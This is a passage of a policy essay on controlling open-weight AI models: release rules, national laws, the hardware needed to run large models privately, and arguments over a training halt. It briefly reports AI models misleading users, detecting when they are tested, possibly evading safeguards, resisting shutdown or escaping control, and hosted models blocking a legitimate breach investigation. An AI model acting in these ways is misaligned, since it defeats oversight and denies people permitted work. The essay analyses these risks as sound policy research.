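| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Further analysis, risk reduction and approval by an internal ethics committee; possibly release in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

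If DeepSeek can't show that margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. It can still sell access through its own service, which it assesses separately.

This is a change for a company that became known for giving away its best models. But the levels are relative, so a model can move down without becoming any safer, which makes L3 closer to a waiting period than a prohibition. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that equals the best closed one at hacking, and keeps it private. Some months later the closed developers have better models, and the same weights now count as L2. If another company then publishes something better, they count as L1. The move to L2 makes sense only if defenders have already used the better closed models to fix the flaws that DeepSeek's model could find. By the time the weights reach L1, the ability is already public, so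 releasing them would add little risk.

A fixed capability threshold avoids the problem. Regulators would decide in advance that nobody may publish a model that, for example, gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, regardless of what other models can do. They would have to revise the threshold if such help became available anyway. For now, a government would have to choose the threshold mainly by expert judgement, which is how DeepSeek says it sets its own red lines.

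Any threshold for restricting release needs a test that reflects how people could use the downloaded model. DeepSeek will test open-weight candidates without the filters on its hosted service, since downloaders won't have them. A stricter test would also include retraining the model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Without retraining, the results reflect the model's refusals as well as its abilities, and attackers may remove those refusals within a week of publication.

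Staged release makes use of the lag. Tindal could first offer its new model through its own service, watch for misuse for three or four months, and publish the weights if nothing alarming happened. It would lose little by waiting, because a model worth downloading is usually still worth downloading three months later. The hospital would have to wait, or send its notes to Tindal in the meantime. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* suggests that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. That would help researchers and hospitals, but the weights could leak from any recipient.

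Just Security has also argued for deciding model by model, because export controls on open models would require developers to verify every user's identity, which would destroy open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. Deciding case by case fits the evidence better than either extreme. Most open models add little danger and considerable benefit, but the few that come close to the best closed models in hacking or biology should be tested before release. Those few come mostly from a handful of Chinese companies, so a rule that binds only American developers would miss most of them.

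### The law on publishing weights

*Beyond the Binary* finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should openly release advanced models, and the three main jurisdictions have taken quite different approaches.

The EU's AI Act doesn't forbid publishing weights. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models that do pose systemic risk have the same duties whether or not the weights are public, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by ordering a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling published weights would remove the official download page but not the copies people had already made.

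The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered whether to restrict the release of model weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act, or accept and promote openness. In July 2024 it chose the second option. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions on the models available then, and advised the government to collect more evidence and keep the power to intervene.

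In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The rule exempted all published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The second exemption made marginal risk part of the rule, so each stronger open model would automatically have loosened the controls on closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the arrangement for controlling a narrow class of models while leaving out most open development. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish weights.

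The export controls of June 2026 concern access to a company's models rather than the public release of weights. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order was new in two ways. The department treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it treated remote access as an export, although for years its published opinions had said that remote access to cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

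On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and by 1 July it had reversed the ban on Fable 5. The order never applied to published weights or to any company other than Anthropic. It shows that Washington can interrupt a hosted service within a day, which no government can do to a downloaded model.

The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and use it, and marketed it as a model without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as a response to Washington. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, which therefore probably affected the advertising more than the release. Still, the release showed that controlling American closed models does little to restrict open models from other countries.

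American officials have since begun considering action against the Chinese models themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", and Lawfare has reported discussion of making companies liable for hosting such models. The stated grievance is largely that Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models, so sanctions might punish the copying regardless of whether a given model is dangerous. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are an obvious candidate, since many customers rent access to an open model instead of running their own copy. Pressure on hosts would not stop people who have already downloaded the weights from running the model themselves.

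An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to voluntarily submit models for a cyber review of up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open models should face the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. The review matters more for open models because it is the last chance to change the outcome. Several states have gone further than the federal government. California's frontier-safety law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious incidents, and New York's takes effect in 2027.

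China regulates AI services more tightly than either. Every public-facing service must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. But these rules apply mainly to online services inside China. According to Actualno, Chinese companies have treated the weights they release on international platforms as research tools. A company can therefore need official approval to offer a model to the public in China, even though people abroad can download its weights.

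In September 2026 China's standards committee for cybersecurity published the third version of its AI safety framework, the first to warn that the most powerful models could evade their safeguards and resist being shut down. The framework is non-binding guidance. DeepSeek's policy followed three months later, and for now it is probably the most specific condition on publishing a leading Chinese model's weights. DeepSeek itself decides whether it has met the condition and can change it.

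## Can people be stopped from running weights they already have?

Tindal can cancel its next upload, but it can't take back its first model. The hospital in Porto has a copy, and so do many people Tindal can't identify. A government that wanted to stop them all from running it would have to find the copies, control the machines that can run them, or persuade the owners that running them isn't worth the risk.

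### What running a large model takes

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in memory that the processor can read quickly. The memory they need is:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A model that size would fit on 13 H100 chips, which have 80 GB of memory each, or eight H200s, which have 141 GB each. The chips also need working memory, mainly to store results from the conversation so far, so longer conversations need more.

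Storing each weight in fewer bits makes the model smaller, at some cost in accuracy. *HyPAIC* (Ha, Rhee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the memory maker SK Hynix, gives sizes for two Chinese open models in a 4-bit format that uses about 4.5 bits per weight. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with a trillion weights, needs 562.5 GB, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, needs 900 GB. Kimi K2.5 would fit on four H200s with only 1.5 GB to spare, so running it would take five in practice.

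Both models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the machine still has to hold all the weights, because the next token may use different ones. Such models are therefore well suited to a cheap machine with plenty of fairly slow memory, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for running AI. The table leaves out working memory, and the H100 price covers only the chips.

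| Hardware | Memory | Approximate price | Largest model at 4.5 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | $2,500 | 57 billion weights |
| One DGX Spark | 128 GB | $4,700 | 227 billion |
| Eight DGX Sparks | 1,024 GB | $38,000 | 1.8 trillion |
| One DGX Station | 748 GB | $80,000 | 1.3 trillion |
| Thirteen H100s | 1,040 GB | $390,000 | 1.8 trillion |

Ha and colleagues estimate, from a simulation, that eight linked Sparks would run Kimi K2.5 at an acceptable speed. Together they draw at most 1.9 kilowatts, about as much as an electric heater, so nobody could identify them from their power use. A single Spark could also run the model by reading the weights from disk as needed. In the simulation this cut the speed to fewer than ten tokens per second, which Ha and colleagues consider impractical. It would be too slow for a business, but at five tokens per second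 the machine would still write about 430,000 tokens a day, which might be enough for a patient attacker.

People with a single consumer machine have to use smaller models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one top gaming card could run models as good as the world's best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. There appears to be no newer estimate. If the lag has held, a gaming card in December 2026 can match the best models of between December 2025 and June 2026, and will match GPT-6 Astra between March and September 2027.

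Laptops can run fairly large models too, though slowly. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) gives the size of a model with 70 billion weights as 38 GB in 4-bit form. An Apple M4 Max reads 400 GB of memory per second, so it could read those weights about ten times a second and generate about ten tokens per second. Elsewhere the paper gives 32 tokens per second for the same chip, which doesn't fit this arithmetic.

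Future machines may hold much more. Ha and colleagues propose a personal computer that keeps the weights in stacked flash memory, with 576 GB in each stack. In their simulations, one such machine ran a trillion-weight model about as fast as eight Sparks. The design exists only in simulation, powering and cooling it remain difficult, and SK Hynix has an interest in selling the memory. But if a similar machine went on sale, one person could run a model the size of Kimi K2.5 at home without linking several machines.

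### Why nobody can recall the copies

A government could watch engineers wipe a disk that holds the weights, or crush the disk itself. This would prove that one copy was gone, but not that there were no others, such as one on a drive in somebody's desk. Someone who has a file can easily prove it, for example by reading out any part an inspector asks for, but no similar test can prove that someone doesn't have it.

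Barnett applies this argument to a developer that has trained a dangerous model and never published it. Even if secure equipment logged every copy that training leaves behind, someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. The developer could do this more easily than any outside thief because it controls the building. A rival state would therefore have to keep monitoring the developer's computers after the developer claimed to have deleted the weights, and might still miss a copy taken before the monitoring began.

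Getting every copy deleted quickly becomes harder as the number of holders grows. Suppose each holder has a 99% chance of deleting all their copies when told to, independently of the others. With ten holders, the chance that all of them comply is 90%. With 1,000 it is 0.004%, and any remaining holder can supply the others again. The order would still cut the number of holders from 1,000 to about ten. That would greatly reduce a harm that grows with the number of users, such as fraud, but give little protection against a harm that one user could cause alone.

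### Ways to make running a model harder

A government can order websites to remove a model. Most people get open models from a few well-known sites, so removal would stop those who hadn't downloaded the model yet and wouldn't search hard for it. People who already have it could still run it, share copies privately, or upload them in another country. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulate even though its distributors withdrew it.

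Duties on cloud companies would reach more people, because many users of open models never hold a copy. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The companies hosting those models could stop serving them within days, which would also stop attackers who need large models and can't afford the hardware. But the congressional report that Uren discusses says such figures may "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter's billing records don't include what people run on their own machines.

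A customer who rents bare chips could also load a banned model under a different name, or retrain it slightly so that its file no longer matched the original. To catch this, the cloud company would have to inspect what its customers were running, and some chips can now run jobs in a sealed-off part that the company can't read. Running a model can also take far fewer chips than current rules cover. The November export rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies above about 750 H100s, nearly 60 times the number needed to hold a terabyte model.

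Rules on hardware sales have the same difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty requires owners to register linked chips above 16 H100-equivalents, so someone with 13 H100s could run a terabyte model without registering. Eight Sparks would count as four H100-equivalents at most, because the unit measures arithmetic, whereas running a model depends mainly on memory. A limit on memory would cover both, but it would also cover ordinary database servers, many of which have a terabyte or more of memory.

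Barnett and colleagues list limits on sales of personal computers and gaming cards, along with compulsory monitoring of some machines, as possible tools for a halt. They give this their lowest rating for readiness. They hope to exempt consumer computers unless advanced models have already spread, but that is when a government would want to stop people from running those models. Sales limits would affect people buying new machines from ordinary shops, but not those who already owned one or bought one second-hand.

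Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, and members of Congress want to add chip-security provisions to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These measures are meant to keep advanced chips out of China. They might reveal a smuggled server, but they wouldn't show what someone does with a server bought legally.

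Chips that run only approved models would in principle be the most direct control, since having a banned model's weights would then be of little use. But they would restrict only people who buy new chips. Chips already sold and the general-purpose processors in laptops would still run unapproved models.

A country could make it a crime for anyone to possess the weights, whatever hardware they own. The law would work best on those with a lot to lose from prosecution. Companies and universities would delete their copies on their lawyers' advice, and police who found the weights during another investigation could bring a charge before anyone was hurt. The law would not reach people abroad, and the threat of a few more years in prison is unlikely to deter someone already planning a mass killing.

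### Bans so far

Britain has come closest to banning possession of a model. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images. Its targets include AI models optimised for this purpose, according to *Online Safety*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the maximum sentence as five years. In late August the official text of the section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still marked "Prospective", meaning the offence was not yet in force.

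The offence covers only things "made or adapted" to create such images, so owning an ordinary image model probably wouldn't break the law. This limit works because prosecutors can often show what a specialised model is for. Purpose would be much harder to show for a model that can both find software flaws and summarise patients' notes. A government would have to ban that model by name or by what it can do, and someone with a renamed copy might not know that the ban applied.

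American proposals mostly concern where a model was made. Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would ban the import of any AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, with criminal penalties for wilful violations. The ban wouldn't cover copies already in the country, and people could download more in the 180 days between the bill becoming law and the ban taking effect. The bill had one sponsor and was still in its first committee in April 2026, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

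Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, found that the Hawley bill's definition of AI could cover nearly all software. PyTorch, a library many developers use to build neural networks, contains code from Chinese engineers, so American companies might have broken the law by updating it. Gupta and Reddie also doubted that the government could enforce the ban, because the Justice and Commerce Departments had only small teams in the main technology centres. A bill limited to listed models would avoid the first problem, but the same small teams would have to look for copies on millions of private computers.

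Narrower bans have been easier to adopt. Some American agencies and companies had banned DeepSeek's products by mid-2025, when lawmakers proposed the No Adversarial AI Act (Profit by Pakistan Today, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use*, 2025). The bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using listed models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea without an exemption. A Homeland Security order has since excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). In November 2026 two House committee chairmen recommended extending such restrictions to other Chinese models, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

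These bans are weak evidence of whether a government could stop determined people from running a model. An agency controls its own computers and can discipline employees who break its rules. Many of the bans are also meant to protect users from the developer. DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to the company's servers, but a downloaded copy of the model can run without contacting anyone.

Private US companies can still use Chinese models. The Trump administration has considered making them disclose this on their websites, according to three people cited in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Disclosure might embarrass Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, but the rule wouldn't affect someone who wanted to keep their use secret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an outright ban on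 freely available models could violate the constitutional protection of free speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He and another analyst consider procurement rules more workable.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States tried to control another kind of easily copied software, strong encryption, by classing it as a munition and requiring a licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him, by which time anyone abroad who wanted PGP could get it.

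The controls had more effect on people who didn't go looking for strong encryption. American companies gave foreign customers web browsers with deliberately weak encryption, and most customers used the encryption they were given. The government largely lifted the restrictions in 2000, but many websites continued to support the weak version. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make browsers use it, so the old restrictions were still making people less safe.

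The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites encryption as a case in which Washington blamed a technology for its misuse and was too quick to prohibit it. The history supports that warning about the downsides of prohibition. It also gives little reason to expect controls on AI weights to work, because the encryption controls mainly influenced ordinary users. This suited a government that wanted to read foreign communications, since most people's messages stayed easy to read. Most users of a dangerous AI model are harmless, and the government would need to stop the few who would work to get around the rules.

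But PGP ran on any personal computer, while the largest AI models still need tens of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware. Governments can therefore restrict who runs these models by controlling the hardware, which they could never do with encryption. This control will weaken as personal computers gain memory and small models improve.

### The case for control

If a model that could help kill very large numbers of people were already public, controlling who ran it would be one of the few options a government had left, even if that meant monitoring small clusters. The government could also make the attack itself harder, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Such defences would help even against someone running a copy the government had not found, but they might take longer to build than an attacker would need to prepare.

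Controls could also limit the size of an attack. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In simulations by Ha and colleagues, one Spark could run fewer than ten tasks at once at 50 tokens per second each, and it couldn't reach that speed at all with larger models. Running 700 agents that fast would take at least 78 Sparks, costing more than $365,000. An attacker who let the agents work more slowly would need fewer Sparks, but would probably still want to rent chips. Cloud companies that checked their customers could then stop some large attacks, but not someone running one agent at home.

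Imperfect deterrence is still worth having. Many criminals choose whichever tool is cheapest and easiest, and some would give up if they had to buy a server and find a banned file. This is a good argument for modest measures such as removing a model from the main websites. It is a much weaker argument for inspecting private computers, because the modest measures would already have stopped most of the people who are deterred by inconvenience.

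### The case against it

To find out whether a private machine is running a banned model, somebody has to look inside the machine or force its owner to install software that does. The British act lets border officers make travellers unlock their devices, but only if the officers reasonably suspect them of carrying child abuse images. Routine checks for AI models would extend beyond the border and to people whom nobody suspects of a crime. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to have the tools for a halt, concede that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and might not be possible at all.

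A government could monitor only large machines, which would protect most people's privacy today. But the size threshold would have to fall as smaller machines became able to run dangerous models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming card can match a new frontier model within about a year. A government that began by registering servers might then have to choose between checking home computers and admitting that the control no longer worked.

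Lawful users would bear much of the burden of a ban. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren, although his comparison leaves out the expense of running a model privately. In a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The Atlantic Council article, written by the general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, cites that survey in arguing against a ban.

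He also describes what happened after the attack on Hugging Face. The company wanted to use AI to investigate the break-in, but the hosted models it tried blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems. This case makes it harder for supporters of control to keep a promise to ban only dangerous models. Investigating an attack requires understanding how attacks work, so a ban based on hacking ability might take away the tool that defenders needed.

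The hospital in Porto would probably obey a ban within weeks, because it has a public address, a legal department and patients to protect. A criminal group could keep the same file on a portable drive and run it on eight small computers in a flat. Exemptions for hospitals and security teams would reduce the harm to lawful users, but each exempt organisation would hold another copy that someone could steal.

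## Would a halt do more good than harm?

Even if the United States and China could stop large training runs and reliably verify that the other had stopped, they would still have to decide whether to do so. A halt would delay both the benefits and harms of new models, and it would give someone the power to enforce it.

### The case for buying time

The main argument for a halt is that safety research takes time, and competition leaves developers little. Carlsmith thinks many opponents of a slowdown avoid this point. If they accept that in some realistic futures humanity dies out unless development slows, he writes, then for those futures "our plan is to die". He wants governments to build the means of stopping AI and to use them if the evidence of danger grows, but he doesn't conclude that they should stop it today. A halt would also give governments time to train inspectors, pass laws and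 work out how to keep any one group from using AI to take control.

If a halt proves unnecessary, governments can also lift it and developers can train the models they had planned, but nobody could reverse human extinction if continued training caused it. An unnecessary halt could still do permanent harm, because some people who die during it might have lived if better models had led to cures sooner.

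Governments may also get no clear warning. Barnett doubts that they would recognise when it became too late to act, and safety tests may not reveal it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2026), includes a model in which a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a one-in-five chance passes four times out of five. Real tests could be better, but Astra can often tell when someone is testing it.

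### What researchers would do with the time

Carlsmith would use most of the time gained from a halt for alignment research, and would have AI systems do much of it because human researchers are few and slow. This work requires capable models and many chips for inference, and a halt that stops only training leaves both available. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on existing models, so researchers would have plenty of problems to study without newer models.

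Bostrom expects research on today's models to be less productive than research on the system that will be dangerous. He assumes that once that system exists, researchers would make very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, before running out of easier problems. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and pausing briefly before putting it into wide use. These phases are assumptions, but experience gives them some support, since OpenAI's tests of the finished GPT-6.1 Astra revealed its tendency to mislead users.

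If Bostrom is right, the best time for a halt is just before AI reaches the dangerous level, and a halt today would come too early. He adds that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one. The 2023 open letter, which called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, offers a partial test of this fear. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe, yet calls for restraint have grown louder. A larger problem with waiting is that someone has to know where the dangerous level is, and a system that can escape control might do so while researchers are studying it.

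Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book behind the If Anyone Builds It website, would instead use a halt to develop ways of making people more intelligent, so that those people could solve alignment. They don't think today's scientists are clever enough to do it. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would first have to develop the enhancements and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Computer copies of human brains could work faster, but he thinks the technology is still far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. He also doubts that governments could sustain a halt for decades while training methods kept improving. A halt of a few years would suit his plan much better than theirs.

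### What waiting would cost

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply to the 2023 letter, lists drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and education among the benefits that a moratorium would delay. Companies would also struggle to plan hiring and research without knowing whether the government would extend the moratorium. Some of these benefits do not require a new frontier model. Schools can use existing models, and scientists could still train smaller, specialised models for weather or medicine during a halt on very large runs. The loss would be greatest for benefits that depend on much more capable general systems.

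Bostrom thinks this loss could be enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing is also dangerous, because the disease will eventually kill the patient.

His simplest calculation takes the average person to have 40 years left. It supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if:

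(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any chance below 97%, or below 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life. Both figures are break-even points for expected years of life, not levels of risk that Bostrom calls acceptable. Few people would risk the rest of their lives at such odds, and his later models allow for that.

Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the danger faster than people die. For someone who wants to maximise the expected years of people alive today, Bostrom derives:

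best delay in years = ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ r

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and he sets m₀ at 2.5%. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula to four levels of risk.

| Chance of catastrophe now | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
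|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the headings are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. Waiting is usually pointless if research is very slow, and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. The longest delays come at speeds between these, when the danger is high and falls steadily but slowly.

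The results depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% a year is much too high, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. Bostrom chose 2.5% because it matches an average of 40 remaining years of life. The actual death rate during a short delay would be closer to Carlsmith's figure, but it would rise during a long one as the people alive today grew older.

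Bostrom also finds that the best date differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Haggstrom's opinion doesn't follow this pattern. In *Full speed ahead*, he gives his age as 58 and calls the acceleration he thinks Bostrom favours "abhorrent". Bostrom says his models don't imply any particular policy. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he adds that counting only existing people isn't the view he would endorse all things considered.

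People who think AI has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe soon can conclude that a halt would do harm and almost no good. How much harm they should expect depends on why they doubt the danger. Someone who expects AI to remain safe because it will remain fairly weak should also expect the next models to cure fewer diseases, so a halt would do less harm than Bostrom supposes. A halt looks most harmful to someone who expects very powerful systems soon and thinks they will be easy to control.

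### Amodei's objection and the replies

Amodei would oppose a pause even if he didn't fear that authoritarian states would get ahead in AI, because he expects great benefits from the technology and thinks careful companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about safety. He also rejects the idea that the risk from AI is fixed, because it depends on how developers train, test and monitor their models.

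The fear of authoritarian states is an argument against stopping while China continues. It is a much weaker argument against a halt by both countries, unless one of them cheats. The point about dice is right, but it doesn't favour either side, because taking more time is one way developers can improve the odds.

Most of the dispute is therefore about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, even with AI doing much of the research. Amodei gives no figure. He has seen more of the unpublished research than most of his critics, but he also runs a company that would lose a great deal from a halt.

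Pacing by Amodei's method would gain much less time than Lifland wants. The AI Futures Project modelled Amodei's recommended wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model in AI research, generously assuming that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. In the model, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both estimates are very uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the wait alone to gain years.

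The two positions are closer on what governments should be able to do. Amodei would let the government block a frontier training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland agrees, though he expects bitter arguments over individual decisions because the science of measuring risk is so weak. They differ over what should happen while the evidence is unclear. Under Amodei's rule, training continues unless the government finds the danger unacceptable. The AI Futures Project would bar developers from building systems that could threaten humanity's existence until researchers are confident they know how to make them safe.

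### Overhang

Even people who want more time for safety research may oppose a halt, because chips and methods left unused during it (an "overhang") could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that such a jump can happen only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if developers can catch up with where they would otherwise have been.

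After a three-year halt, a developer might soon reach the level it would have reached anyway, or it might resume at its old pace and stay three years behind. AI Impacts expects the result to fall somewhere between these extremes, and doubts that there is a good historical comparison.

How much room builds up depends on what continues during the halt. The table covers a three-year halt in which chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year. It also includes a case in which the lack of large experiments slows improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year.

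| What continues for three years | Growth in chips | Gain from methods | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 36-fold | 27-fold | About 970-fold |
| Chip production only | 36-fold | None | 36-fold |
| Research only | None | 27-fold | 27-fold |
| Research only, slowed | None | 3.4-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Neither | None | None | None |

A halt that only limits the size of training runs would be closest to the first row, because companies would still buy chips to serve customers and look for better methods. Even the last row would leave some room for a jump, because the chips OpenAI was using in December 2025 could perform about 6×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, roughly six times the estimate for Astra's run.

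Developers probably couldn't use a 970-fold increase right away. They learn from each large run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 FLOP should go better for a company that completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also speed up research and bring in money, staff and data for the next ones. A developer that had spent three years without new models would have missed both the experience and these benefits. AI Impacts concludes that these effects make it less realistic that developers would catch up fully after a halt.

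A partial catch-up could still be dangerous. Without a halt, researchers would have some months to study each new ability as it appeared. After a halt, several years of progress might arrive in one or two training runs, just when safety researchers most needed time. Society would also have had no experience with the intermediate models. Overhang could cancel the delay and replace gradual progress with a jump, but it alone wouldn't make AI more capable than it would have been by that date without a halt. Whether people would be worse off depends on what researchers and governments did during the halt, and on how much they would have learned from the intermediate models.

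Supporters of a stricter halt reply that if chip production and research stop too, developers will have far fewer new chips and methods to exploit when the halt ends. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict research, and the hardwired pause would gradually retire the chips that can train. If most of those chips were gone when the pause ended, developers would have to wait for new ones before resuming. AI Impacts also suggests raising the limit gradually, or replacing it with safety audits of each run, so that developers could not exploit all the accumulated chips and methods at once.

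These answers are good on chips but weaker on research, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor. Governments can reduce the overhang further only by accepting more control over researchers.

### Power, control and cheating

Within a country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it. Carlsmith gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. A similar body could let AI companies keep competing while it decided only whether each new step was safe enough.

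Approving new models is harder between rival countries, because nobody is neutral. To approve an American model, an international body would have to examine the methods behind it, and the US government would assume that some of the body's staff would pass them to China. The countries could share their methods openly, combine their work in one international project, or let one dominant power impose its rules on everyone else. In the last two cases, the people who enforced the halt would also control the most powerful AI. This concentration of power is one of Carlsmith's central concerns about a halt. A ban with no procedure for approving new models would avoid the problem, but it would have no good way to end.

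Bostrom warns that if governments exempted their armed forces from a halt, AI work would move into secret military programmes, with less democratic oversight and possibly less competent safety research. A few officers and officials might then control systems that nobody else was allowed to build.

Unrestrained development could concentrate power too. Whichever company or government automated AI research first might gain a lead that nobody could close, and a halt would give others time to prepare. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to publish what they do, and setting an expiry date for their powers. These safeguards would help against gradual abuse, but less against a government that already controlled the inspectors and the only frontier models.

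A halt also needs surveillance. Inspectors could enforce a limit near today's frontier mostly at large data centres, and supporters fairly compare this to the control of nuclear material and chemical weapons, which states already manage without having become totalitarian. The comparison no longer holds as better methods make smaller clusters dangerous. Carlsmith thinks that checking that nobody in the world is secretly researching such methods would take a surveillance system far more frightening than anything needed to control chips. Later governments could use the same system for other purposes.

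Bostrom also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent. When the halt was due to end, officials might extend it a little, and do so repeatedly. Competition would usually make endless delay difficult, but a worldwide halt would remove that pressure, so a more effective halt might last longer.

Cheating could undo a halt's benefits while the countries that comply still bear its drawbacks. Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with invented numbers: a 50% chance of human extinction if one country races to superintelligence, 60% if its rival does so first, and 10% if both hold back. A government that believed these figures would have a strong reason to keep an agreement as long as it expected the other to keep it, because cheating would raise its own people's risk of dying from 10% to 50%. But a government that thought the danger was negligible would see only what it could gain by cheating,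 so a halt gives the best opportunity to whichever government takes the danger least seriously.

### What the public wants

In October 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Another 27% thought the speed was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Four months earlier, YouGov (2026) had put the share who said "too fast" at 65%.

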